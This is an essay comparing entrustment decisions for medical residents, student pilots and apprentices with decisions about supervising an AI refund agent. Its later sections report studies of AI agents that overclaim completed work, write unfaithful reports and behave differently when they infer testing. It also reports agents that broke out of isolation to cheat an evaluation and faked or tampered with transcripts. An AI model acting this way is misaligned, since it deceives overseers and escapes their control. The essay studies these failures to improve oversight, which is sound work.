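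Ratings also rise with each year of training. In the paediatric emergency study, the odds of a high rating were about five times greater in the second year than in the first, and ten times greater in the third. *Comparison of internal medicine applicant and resident characteristics* followed 89 residents through three years of Milestones, the competency ratings that every American residency programme must report. The averages were 3.36, 3.80 and 4.14, with a standard deviation within each year of under 0.2, so one could have guessed a resident's rating quite well from their year alone.

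Residents improve with training, so their ratings on a useful scale should rise. But supervisors know which year a resident is in and what rating is expected for that year. Taiwan's specialty society publishes the expected levels, which for most tasks are 2 in the first year of specialty training and 5 in the last. A busy supervisor can therefore fill in the form without having watched the resident work. Residents in the same year also receive suspiciously similar ratings, given that their examination results differ considerably.

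Comparing ratings with examination scores can also expose prejudice, because the people who mark examinations don't know whose paper it is. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the specialty's certification examination, reports such a comparison in *U.S.-Born Black Medical Residents Continue to Face Bias in Medical Education*. Before Milestones, US-born Black residents were half as likely as US-born white residents to get a top rating. The bias fell when committees and more detailed scales replaced the judgement of a single programme director, but the researchers still found a substantial gap after allowing for examination scores.

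There is less evidence that supervisors mark a resident down after hearing bad things from a colleague. In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback*, 57 raters at five Canadian sites watched videos of the same resident after a favourable report, an unfavourable one or none. The reports made no overall difference to their entrustment ratings. With 19 raters in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and people rating a stranger on video have less at stake than supervisors who will see the resident the next day.

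### Whether the rating records a real decision

Entrustment scales are meant to avoid some of these errors by asking supervisors how closely they need to supervise, which they have to decide anyway. Hatala, Ginsburg and colleagues (2019), in *Entrustment Ratings in Internal Medicine Training*, doubt that this works outside procedures. A surgeon watching a resident remove an appendix can see where the task starts and ends, and knows whether she had to take over. On a medical ward, the work is spread over days and many patients, and the supervisor oversees most of it without being present. A question about how much help the resident needed may have no clear answer, in which case the entrustment rating is "just another rating", in the words of the paper's subtitle.

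In *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021) observed ten pairs of attendings and senior residents in Canadian hospitals for up to seven hours on each of two days, and asked both members of each pair about what had happened. They found 37 incidents in which the attending stepped in, or might have been expected to. They had deliberately recruited attendings with a reputation for adjusting their supervision to the resident, so supervision should have been more likely to track competence here than in most settings.

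The amount of help attendings gave mostly didn't reflect their opinion of the resident. While supervising one resident, an attending took over a team meeting, handled the paperwork on a patient's fitness to drive, treated patients directly, and helped with two difficult cases. This resident would look weak on a scale based on help given. But the attending called the resident "a very strong clinician" and explained that the weekend was coming, with few services available, and that one of the conditions was rare. Another attending discovered that a resident working alone overnight had delayed important care, and thought less of the resident afterwards, but did not supervise any more closely.

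A third attending judged a resident capable of running team meetings and gradually stopped going to them. A couple of days later, it became clear that the resident could have used some help. The attending could honestly have chosen the rating "I did not need to be there" on the day, but it would have been wrong.

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) offers a two-step explanation. A supervisor first forms an intention to trust, based on the trainee and on the supervisor's own character and experience. The risk of the case, the time of day and the help available then determine how much supervision the trainee gets. For example, a supervisor may give an urgent task to a novice because nobody else is around. Anyone who infers a trainee's ability from the level of supervision therefore has to account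 for the supervisor and the circumstances.

Surgical trainees can also get more supervision than their performance suggests they need. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites research on cancer operations which found that trainees who performed at a practice-ready level or better got the lowest level of supervision in under a quarter of cases. Law, billing rules or a nervous attending can keep a competent resident under close supervision.

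Gilchrist and colleagues want supervisors to record why they stepped in. Their sample was small and probably skewed towards good residents, so it provides little evidence of how attendings treat poor ones. But a note such as "I took over because it was Friday" would explain many low scores.

### Whether residents are ready when they finish

Even if everyone agreed on the ratings, it would matter how people counted them. The news site MDedge reported on a study in which supervising surgeons rated general surgery residents operation by operation. They rated residents in their last six months of training as competent 96% of the time for removing an appendix and 71% of the time for removing part of the colon.

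A later analysis of 927 final-year residents used a stricter standard. It estimated how many had at least a 90% chance that a supervisor would rate them ready to practise independently. The share was 97.4% for removing the appendix, 82.4% for removing the gallbladder, 24% for repairing groin hernias, and 5.3% for removing part of the colon.

The figures for the colon can both be right, because a resident who looks ready in seven operations out of ten contributes to an average of 71% but fails the 90% test. The 90% test seems more useful to a hospital about to leave that resident alone with a patient.

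Residents were even less confident. Jensen, Anand and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 7.7% of graduating residents felt able to do all ten of the common operations on the list. But Lazar and colleagues describe a survey in which 90% of young surgeons already in practice said they had been prepared for the job, while their senior colleagues thought more than half of new surgeons were unprepared. It is hard to resolve this disagreement with more opinion surveys.

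### What happens to the patients

The obvious way to test the ratings is to check whether highly rated trainees go on to have healthier patients. Nearly all the research uses Milestones, a related system that rates competencies rather than tasks, so it tests entrustment ratings only indirectly.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) report the largest study in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 admissions of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience.

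Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference in deaths is about three per thousand admissions. Patients of doctors with high Milestone ratings did no better on any measure than patients of doctors with low ratings. Their seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher, with a confidence interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. The Milestone rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to capture what the examination tests, did not predict patients' outcomes either.

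That is a bad result for the ratings, though the confidence interval does not rule out a modest benefit. Gray also works for the board that sets the examination. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), he says the findings support the view that a good standardised examination gives more meaningful feedback than subjective judgements, "regardless of how well constructed". That goes too far, because every doctor in the study had already spent years under supervisors who let them finish training. Nobody knows how well the examination would sort people who had not.

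Studies of surgeons have had mixed results. A national study of 701 general surgeons compared ratings from their last year of residency with their patients' outcomes in the first two years of practice. Surgeons rated proficient had complications in 23% of operations, and those rated not yet proficient had them in 22%. Ratings of technical skill were no better at predicting patients' outcomes.

*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) did find a link between ratings and major complications. The study covered 327 new vascular surgeons and 4,213 repairs of a swollen aorta, and used only the 15 of 31 ratings that experts had picked in advance as relevant to this operation. It compared each surgeon with others from the same training programme. In programmes with an average rating of 3.5, a surgeon rated one point higher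 than another had half the odds of a major complication.

The link was weaker in programmes that gave higher marks. At an average of 3.75 it was no longer statistically significant, and at 4.0 it had almost disappeared. Three-quarters of the programmes averaged 3.77 or more, so the encouraging result comes from the minority that marked strictly. Smith and colleagues suggest that those programmes were wary of grade inflation and used more of the scale. This is plausible, but the confidence intervals are very wide, and half the surgeons had done eight of these operations or fewer. Some of the researchers worked for the council that runs Milestones, so here too an organisation's staff found in favour of their own instrument.

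Ratings predict an outcome better when it is close to what the supervisor saw, and how a resident talks to patients appears to be one such outcome. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) linked ratings of 1,349 family doctors, internists and obstetricians to 87,885 patient surveys. Of the patients whose doctors had higher ratings for communication, 83.2% gave the doctor the top overall score, compared with 79.7% for doctors with lower ratings. On questions about listening and explaining, the higher-rated doctors were about 16 places higher in a national ranking of 100.

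Defenders of the ratings have two main replies to the disappointing studies. They argue that almost all trainees get similar marks near the end of training, and marks that hardly vary can't predict much. They also argue that doctors don't work alone, so patients' outcomes don't depend only on the individual doctor. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of American licensing examinations, differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, while differences between doctors accounted for only 5%.

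The second reply is true but does not explain Gray and colleagues' result. The doctors with high examination scores worked in the same hospitals as the other doctors, with the same nurses and equally sick patients, and the examination still predicted deaths. The narrow range of the ratings is a better defence, because it fits Smith and colleagues' finding in strict programmes and because examinations are designed to spread people out. But this defence implies that the ratings would work only if supervisors were willing to use more of the scale. Smith and colleagues make the more practical point that a resident takes the certification examination after training has ended, when it is too late to help, whereas a low rating with 18 months to go can still lead to extra teaching.

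No one knows yet whether task-based ratings will do better. Diaconescu and colleagues had 186,242 microassessments, but only about 19 per resident over two years, and some of the averages for particular operations may be based on only two assessments. The first surgeons to train under the national scheme graduate in 2028. ABMS, the umbrella body for American specialty boards, says a research consortium to study the effect on patients is still being set up. The American Board of Surgery will have to choose its standards before anyone knows which levels keep patients safe. It will start setting them in February 2027 and may require particular numbers and levels from 2030.

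### Watching the refund agent

An employee who reviews the refund agent's drafts has a role like the attending's and will probably make similar mistakes. Reviewing is dull, most drafts are fine, and the company has just paid for a new version that is supposed to be better than the last one. The employee may rate the new version higher just because it is supposed to be better, as supervisors seem to do with third-year residents.

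Some of these problems are easier to fix in a shop than in a hospital. The software can pick cases at random instead of letting employees choose which to rate, and can prompt for the rating before the employee moves on. It can hide which version wrote the draft. It can also show the same draft to two employees separately, so the shop can find out how much of the variation in ratings comes from the drafts and how much from the employees. In Chen and colleagues' study, no two supervisors separately rated a trainee with the same patient.

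*The Reliability of Rater Variability*, a commentary on medical ratings, says that judges agree when the performance is short and has predictable parts, when judging is their only job, and when they mark each performance immediately and then see how their marks compare with other people's. It argues that hospital work can meet almost none of these conditions. Ordinary refund requests could meet most of them.

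The number of drafts that employees send unchanged deserves more suspicion. Like the ward attendings' help, it records what the employee did, and the reason may be unrelated to the agent. An employee might rewrite a good message because the customer is a regular, or send a poor one because the workday is almost over. A box where employees can give their reason would help here as well.

Even careful employees may all share a mistaken idea of what a good decision looks like. The shop therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on their impressions, such as a few hundred old requests for which experienced staff have worked out the right answers. Whoever writes the agent's instructions shouldn't see these requests. The test should include difficult cases and report them separately, because an agent that handles every cracked kettle correctly can average 96% and still get most stained coats wrong.

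The shop also has to find out what happened to the customers. Complaints and bank disputes will reveal some of the honest people the agent refused, but almost none of the people it paid by mistake, because a customer who receives £40 he wasn't owed has no reason to write in. To find mistaken payments, somebody has to recheck a random sample of closed cases from the beginning.

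## Honesty, reliability and asking for help

A supervisor about to leave the room wants to know how well the trainee does the task and what the trainee will do if it is too hard. A skill rating gives little information about the second.

Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008) found in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* that supervisors deciding whether a trainee could work alone considered knowledge and skill, awareness of limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. A conscientious resident checks the blood test, and a truthful one who forgot to check it says so when the attending asks. The researchers watched 88 members of internal and emergency medicine teams for 216 hours, then conducted brief interviews, followed by 36 longer ones built around video scenes.

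Supervisors also relied on how trainees talked. That is reasonable with people, because someone who has examined a patient usually describes the patient differently from someone who hasn't. It is a bad way to judge AI agents, because they can write a fluent, well-organised report on work they have not done.

*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) later drew together 13 publications on what supervisors look for and identified five traits: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Humility here means recognising one's limits, asking for help and accepting feedback. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) argues that humility distinguishes trust in a trainee from trust in general. The supervisor can still step in, but often only if the trainee asks for help.

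### The resident who didn't ring twice

*Balancing Supervision and Independence in Residency Training* (Buchanan and Michelfelder, 2015) discusses a fictional first-year resident called Chad. On a night shift in the emergency department, he treats a four-year-old girl with a high fever and ear pain. She gets worse, and he begins to worry about meningitis. He puts off ringing the attending because it is late and he doesn't want to seem unable to make his own decisions. When he does ring, the attending says it is probably an ear infection and tells him to wait. An hour later he is still worried, so he performs a spinal tap with only a nurse to help. There are no complications, and the result rules out meningitis.

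Chad didn't have to call the attending a second time because he knew how to do a spinal tap. The girl would have been safer with a resident who had never done one, because that resident would have had to call again, and the attending could then have reconsidered the diagnosis or come in to supervise. Buchanan and Michelfelder put some of the blame on the attending, who could have told Chad to call back if he still had doubts. They also think Chad would have deserved the same criticism for overstepping if the test had found meningitis. This seems right, since one lucky result would not make his next unsupervised decision any safer.

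A hypothetical example shows how much asking for help can matter. Suppose one resident never calls anyone and treats 95 out of 100 patients correctly, so five get the wrong treatment. A second resident would treat only 85 correctly on her own, but she calls the attending about 13 of the 15 she would have got wrong, and about ten more that she could have managed. This takes 23 calls, but if the attending gets all of those patients right, only two get the wrong treatment.

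Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'*, describe trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. Trainees have some reason to be reluctant. In *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, one supervisor recalled hesitating to trust a fourth-year resident who had asked a second-year question. Supervisors in the same study also saw overconfidence as a warning sign, so a trainee can lose their trust either by asking for help or by not asking. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* reports that trainees whose supervisors give them almost total autonomy worry that nobody will recognise their limitations.

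The harm can be serious when supervision fails. The patient-safety newsletter *June SPS 2026* (2026) reports that in Candello, a database of malpractice cases, death or severe injury occurred in 57% of cases that alleged poor oversight of trainees, compared with 45% of all cases. This may be partly because people examine supervision more closely after a patient dies.

### The same traits in an agent

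For AI tools in medical education, Gin and colleagues reduce the list to three traits: ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). The three come from a general theory of trust published in 1995, so they don't include humility as a separate trait. The omission may not matter for a tool whose every output goes to a teacher, but it matters a great deal for a refund agent that can pay a customer before anyone has looked at the case. The shop would therefore do better to start from ten Cate and Chen's five traits.

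| Trait | In a trainee | What the shop could measure in its refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can do the task in varied situations | Share of correct decisions on old requests with known answers |
| Humility | Recognises limits and asks for help | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy; how many of its likely mistakes it passes to an employee |
| Integrity | Is truthful and acts in the patient's interest | Whether its reports match the logs; whether customers with the same evidence get the same decision |
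| Reliability | Is conscientious and predictable | Whether it opens every photograph; whether it decides the same way when the same request arrives twenty times |
| Agency | Acts on a need outside strict duties | Whether it flags a dangerous kettle when the customer only wants a refund |

Benevolence falls under integrity in this table and is the hardest part to measure. The shop can check whether the agent treats customers fairly, but a supervisor who thinks a resident means well also expects the resident to behave well in situations nobody has thought to test.

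### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The shop can ask the agent how likely each decision is to be right, and then compare the answers with the results. A common summary is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the decisions into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more decisions:

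Calibration error = sum over bands of (share of decisions in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

If the agent gives a confidence of 90% for 100 refunds and gets 70 right, that band has a gap of 0.20.

Current agents tend to be overconfident, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the largest gap was for a Gemini model that, after finishing its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77% when it was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to produce the most accurate estimates. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder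 tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

Experience within a task doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Several became less overconfident after seeing a record of their past successes and failures, but others did not. The shop could try adding such a record to its agent's instructions, which would create a new version of the agent.

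Good calibration alone is not enough. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and reports 90% confidence on every refund has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which refunds to check. For that, the agent's confidence needs to be lower on the refunds it gets wrong.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows that training can help with both. In a simulated household, training cut a small agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at its tasks. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A refund agent with the same weakness might give low confidence for stained coats in general but fail to flag the particular coat whose photograph it had misread.

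### Handing over the right cases

How confident an agent should be before acting alone depends on what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Suppose it costs the shop £2 of an employee's time to decide a refund and £40 when the agent gets one wrong. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting alone costs (1 − p) × £40 on average. This is more than £2 whenever p is below 95%, so the agent should hand over those cases. In general:

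Threshold = 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of a mistake)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, most of them small or old by now, on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded whether it acted or handed the decision over. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%. For four other models, that threshold was 91% or above. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

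They also worked out each model's estimate of its own accuracy without that information. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some online comments.

Instructions can improve a model's decisions about whether to act or hand over. The share GPT-5-mini got right rose from 65% to 87% when it was told that a mistake was four times as bad as handing over and was allowed to reason more.

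The formula assumes that the employee who receives the case gets it right. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that an escalation rate alone does not show what happens to the cases people receive.

In ordinary work, nobody tells the agent how accurate it is likely to be, and it has to discover partway through a task that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them unclear, and let the agent ask a simulated colleague for them. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

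| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 obtained 23% of the facts. These tasks are strict, because an agent that misses one fact out of five fails. The companies have also released stronger models since then. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It solved more tasks as a result, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

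An agent's answers about when it would ask for help are a poor substitute for watching it work. Every model in *DelegationBench* (2026) stopped to ask the user less often when it was carrying out a task than when it was judging a proposed action. The shop should therefore test its agent on old requests, using a payment tool that looks real but sends no money. Of the requests the agent would have got wrong, the shop should count how many it handed over. On this measure, the second resident in the invented example would score 13 out of 15.

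### Whether reports match the logs

An attending who was asleep during a resident's night shift has to rely mostly on the resident's account of it, while a company can check an agent's account against a log of everything the agent did.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this for 12 models. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to look for security problems in a billing service, and to report how they had done it. The files were all short enough for the models to take in. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by that lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, which is a failure of conscientiousness.

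In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention that it hadn't. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no better at disclosing what they had skipped.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%. But users of this last group knew that somebody still had to check the rest, much as the attending learns about a patient when the weaker resident calls for help.

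These rates probably exaggerate how often agents mislead people in general. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and awkward, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better guide to everyday work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database by adding code to create the missing tables, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. This was discovered only after the user restarted the server and saw the same errors.

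Agents' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents built or improved other agents and then reported on the work. The records contradicted nine of the reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for a company to spend its checking time on reports that claim success.

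Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Checking a refund agent should be easier, since the log will show whether the agent opened the photograph it describes.

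The laboratories know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had earlier trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs.

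### From conduct to character

A supervisor who catches a resident inventing a test result will probably doubt everything else he tells her. If he has admitted several mistakes, she will expect him to admit the next one, even in a situation new to them both. She can make these guesses because she knows from her own life how embarrassment and ambition affect people, and because he has a career to lose and a reputation that follows him from ward to ward. Her guesses can be wrong, since people behave better while they are being assessed and some employees make less effort once probation ends.

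The shop has much less basis for trusting an agent. Patil and colleagues note that an AI system is not accountable. The shop can withdraw a dishonest agent, but it has little reason to think that the prospect of withdrawal will keep the agent honest.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that a good record could mislead if a model's training tasks were so easy that it always did the work it reported. Training would then have rewarded announcing success as much as doing the work. A model that had learned only to announce success would have the same record as one that had learned to do the work, until it was given a long or tedious task. A hundred accurate reports about cracked kettles are therefore weak evidence that a model will report accurately on a dispute that runs to forty messages.

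Models may also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, an inference researchers call evaluation awareness. Smyth and colleagues regard it as a major threat to safety tests and wrote plain, natural prompts to reduce it. If models overclaim more when they seem to be unobserved, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the measured ones.

Agents may tamper with the record of their work when they expect someone to check it. Smyth and colleagues report an incident this year in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they tried out ways to tamper with these. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

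A company can still collect evidence about an agent that a supervisor cannot collect about a resident. The shop can give its agent the same request a hundred times, changing only how politely the customer writes. It can mix old requests into the queue so that the test looks like any other work. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for patterns that appear when it makes false statements or recognizes a test. These methods are imperfect, though, and a shop that rents its model from a laboratory would depend on the laboratory to use them.

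The shop can use repeated trials and trustworthy logs to predict what one agent version will do in cases like those it has tested, possibly better than a supervisor can predict what a resident will do. They are less useful for unforeseen cases, where a supervisor relies on her belief that the resident means well. Gin and colleagues distinguish trusting someone from betting on them. They observe that a bettor can also assess ability and integrity, but trust adds a belief in the other party's benevolence. By that definition, the shop is betting on its refund agent. This can be sensible if the shop limits the possible harm, for instance by keeping the £50 cap and sending every injury claim to a person, and takes its evidence from payment records that the agent cannot edit.

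## Who signs off, and when a sign-off lapses

Somebody at the shop has to decide whether to make that bet, and for how long. A sign-off records such a decision. In it, an authorised person states that someone may do a task at a given level of independence. Hospitals, flying schools and employers of apprentices have rules about who may give a sign-off, what evidence they need, and what ends it. The aviation rules are the most precise, and probably the most useful to a company with an AI agent.

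### How a residency programme decides

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the United States. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) requires each programme to have a clinical competency committee with at least three members of its teaching faculty. The committee reviews every resident's evaluations at least twice a year. The programme must collect these evaluations from several people, who may include attendings, other residents, patients and other staff. The committee then advises the programme director, who has final responsibility for promotion.

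A committee helps because nobody sees all of a resident's work. An attending may notice one late call and a nurse another, and each may blame it on a bad night. ACGME's *Running the Clinical Competency Committee Meeting* (2020) recommends that all members share what they know about each resident, to reduce groupthink. It warns that the discussion can suffer when the programme director speaks first. It also encourages dissent, because minority opinions often lead to better decisions even when they are wrong.

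The director's position is awkward because the director is also the residents' advocate, adviser and confidant. According to *Starting a Clinical Competency Committee*, some programme requirements bar the director from chairing the committee. In other programmes, the director may choose not to chair it so that the committee can reach its own recommendation. A revision ACGME proposed in September 2026 would leave the final decision with the director but require at least three faculty members on the committee to have extensive contact with the residents.

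*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* describes a narrower document, the statement of awarded responsibility (STAR). It certifies that the trainee may do one EPA without supervision, and colleagues can look up what that includes in the EPA's written description. A STAR may have no legal force, but it changes what other people expect. The subtitle of *Entrustment as Assessment* refers to the ability, the right and the duty to act. Once a resident has permission to manage deliveries alone, the ward can call her at three in the morning and expect her to come, and a more senior doctor may stay at home.

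Ten Cate and Taylor want the evidence for such a decision to cover a representative range of patients, show consistent work and, for some tasks, include the views of other professions. They also recommend that the supervisor discuss with the trainee how they would handle unusual patients and complications. Even a simple question like "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" can be revealing. The shop should test its agent with a baffling case instead of asking it that question.

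How soon permission for an EPA should expire depends on the task. Some tasks need practice every week or month, while a doctor can leave others for a few years without much harm. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a survey in which directors of surgical programmes saw a marked loss of skill in residents after time away on research, usually one to three years. They compare a new graduate to a new car, which is guaranteed only for a set number of years or miles. A doctor whose permission has expired can give up the task, or work under supervision until colleagues trust them with it again. But a training institution can't enforce this on a doctor who has left, so the expiry date is only advisory unless a regulator steps in.

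### A student pilot's first solo

American pilots face expiry dates with legal force, beginning with their first flight alone. The conditions are in the eCFR's *Solo requirements for student pilots*. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its federal regulations.)

The student first takes a knowledge test given by the instructor. It covers the general flying rules, the airspace around the airport where the solo will take place, and the handling and limits of the model of aircraft the student will fly. The regulation sets no pass mark, but the instructor must go through every wrong answer with the student before authorising the flight.

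Before flying a single-engine aeroplane solo, the student must also train in 15 manoeuvres and procedures, including taxiing, crosswind landings, recovering from a stall, abandoning a landing and approaching the runway after a simulated engine failure. A first solo is normally a few circuits of the airport in good weather, so if nothing goes wrong the student will need only some of these. The rest are required because nobody else will be on board to help if something does. Similarly, a shop should test its refund agent on more than ordinary refunds, including what it does when the payment system times out halfway through or when two orders have the same number.

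An instructor who judges the student proficient and safe signs an endorsement in the student's logbook for that make and model of aircraft. The instructor must have trained the student within the 90 days before the flight. To fly solo at night, the student needs night training at that airport and a separate endorsement.

The eCFR's *Flight instructor limitations and qualifications* adds that the instructor must have found the student ready to fly safely "under known circumstances". The instructor can write further limits in the logbook, such as a maximum wind speed. Before a solo cross-country flight, an instructor must check the student's planning and equipment against the conditions at the time. To fly solo in the busiest class of controlled airspace, the student must have trained in that specific area or at that specific airport. A special regulation in the eCFR requires someone without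 a helicopter rating to have at least 20 hours of instruction in the Robinson R-22, a small helicopter, before flying one alone.

An instructor can still sign an endorsement without checking everything it covers. FLYING, an aviation magazine, points out that two laps around the airport don't give an instructor time to check all 15 items. It advises voiding the endorsement if the learner is not yet safe.

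### Staying current

A pilot who hasn't flown enough recently keeps the licence but can lose the right to use parts of it. The eCFR's *Recent flight experience* normally requires a pilot to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in the same category and class of aircraft, before carrying passengers. To carry passengers at night, the pilot must have made three of each at night. To fly on instruments, the pilot must have practised six instrument approaches and some other procedures within the past six months.

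The longer a pilot's practice has lapsed, the more evidence the pilot has to produce. A pilot who has fallen behind on daytime landings can't carry passengers, but may fly alone to make the three required landings and then carry passengers again without anyone's permission. A pilot whose instrument practice has been out of date for more than six months has to pass a proficiency check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person.

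The eCFR's *Flight review* requires most pilots, however often they fly, to spend at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor every 24 months. Passing certain other tests or checks counts instead. The instructor chooses which manoeuvres to review, but the session must cover the current operating rules, so even an excellent pilot has to learn what has changed.

Three landings on one calm afternoon don't prove much, and the regulations contain no evidence for choosing 90 days over 60 or 120. A company should adopt the principle but not the specific numbers. Some aviation permissions don't expire at all. A qualified pilot needs an endorsement to fly solo in an aircraft for which they don't yet hold the rating, and that endorsement has no time limit, according to a legal interpretation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

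### What hours prove, and what a test proves

Apprenticeships raise the separate question of whether time on the job should count as evidence. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship Training Approaches* (2026) describes three ways for an apprentice to finish. In a time-based programme, the apprentice completes at least 2,000 hours of supervised work on a listed set of processes. In a competency-based programme, the apprentice demonstrates each skill in written and practical tests, however long that takes. A hybrid programme requires both a minimum number of hours and the demonstrations.

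Two thousand logged hours show that an apprentice electrician has worked for about a year and that others had plenty of chances to notice if she was careless, but not that she can wire a fuse box. A practical test shows that she could wire one on the day with an assessor watching, but gives little idea of how she works when she is tired and unobserved. The hybrid approach requires both the hours and the test, which gives an employer both kinds of evidence but holds back a fast learner until the hours are up.

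The department has been moving away from fixed periods. In its March circular, it withdrew a rule that competency-based apprentices must be registered for 12 months, and another that nobody could receive a certificate after less than six months with the sponsor, the organisation running the programme. It still recommends that officials check the paperwork carefully when someone finishes that quickly, and it encourages sponsors to hold a final assessment, even in time-based programmes.

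A fixed agent doesn't improve with practice, but supervised hours still provide a sample of its behavior. Suppose the agent makes a certain serious mistake once in every 1,000 requests. The chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% only at about 3,000 requests. A test of 300 requests would miss it about three times in four. This argues for something like the hybrid, with a demanding test of known difficult cases and a long supervised run to find the ones nobody thought of. The run only helps if somebody checks the agent's decisions and the requests resemble those it will receive after promotion.

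### Whether the coach should be the judge

The three settings separate teaching from judging to different degrees. Attendings both teach and evaluate residents, and some may also sit on the committee. Only an instructor who has trained a student pilot may sign for the first solo. An examiner gives the final test for the licence, although the FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* notes that examiners rely on the instructor's recommendation. An apprentice's sponsor runs the training, verifies the skills and certifies completion, and a government agency then issues the certificate.

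The argument for letting the coach judge is that the coach knows the candidate. An instructor who has flown with a student for weeks has seen the student tired, surprised and overconfident, and an examiner might see none of that in one flight. This argument is much weaker for an agent, because someone who has never worked with the refund agent can read the log of everything it has done and test it on any number of cases.

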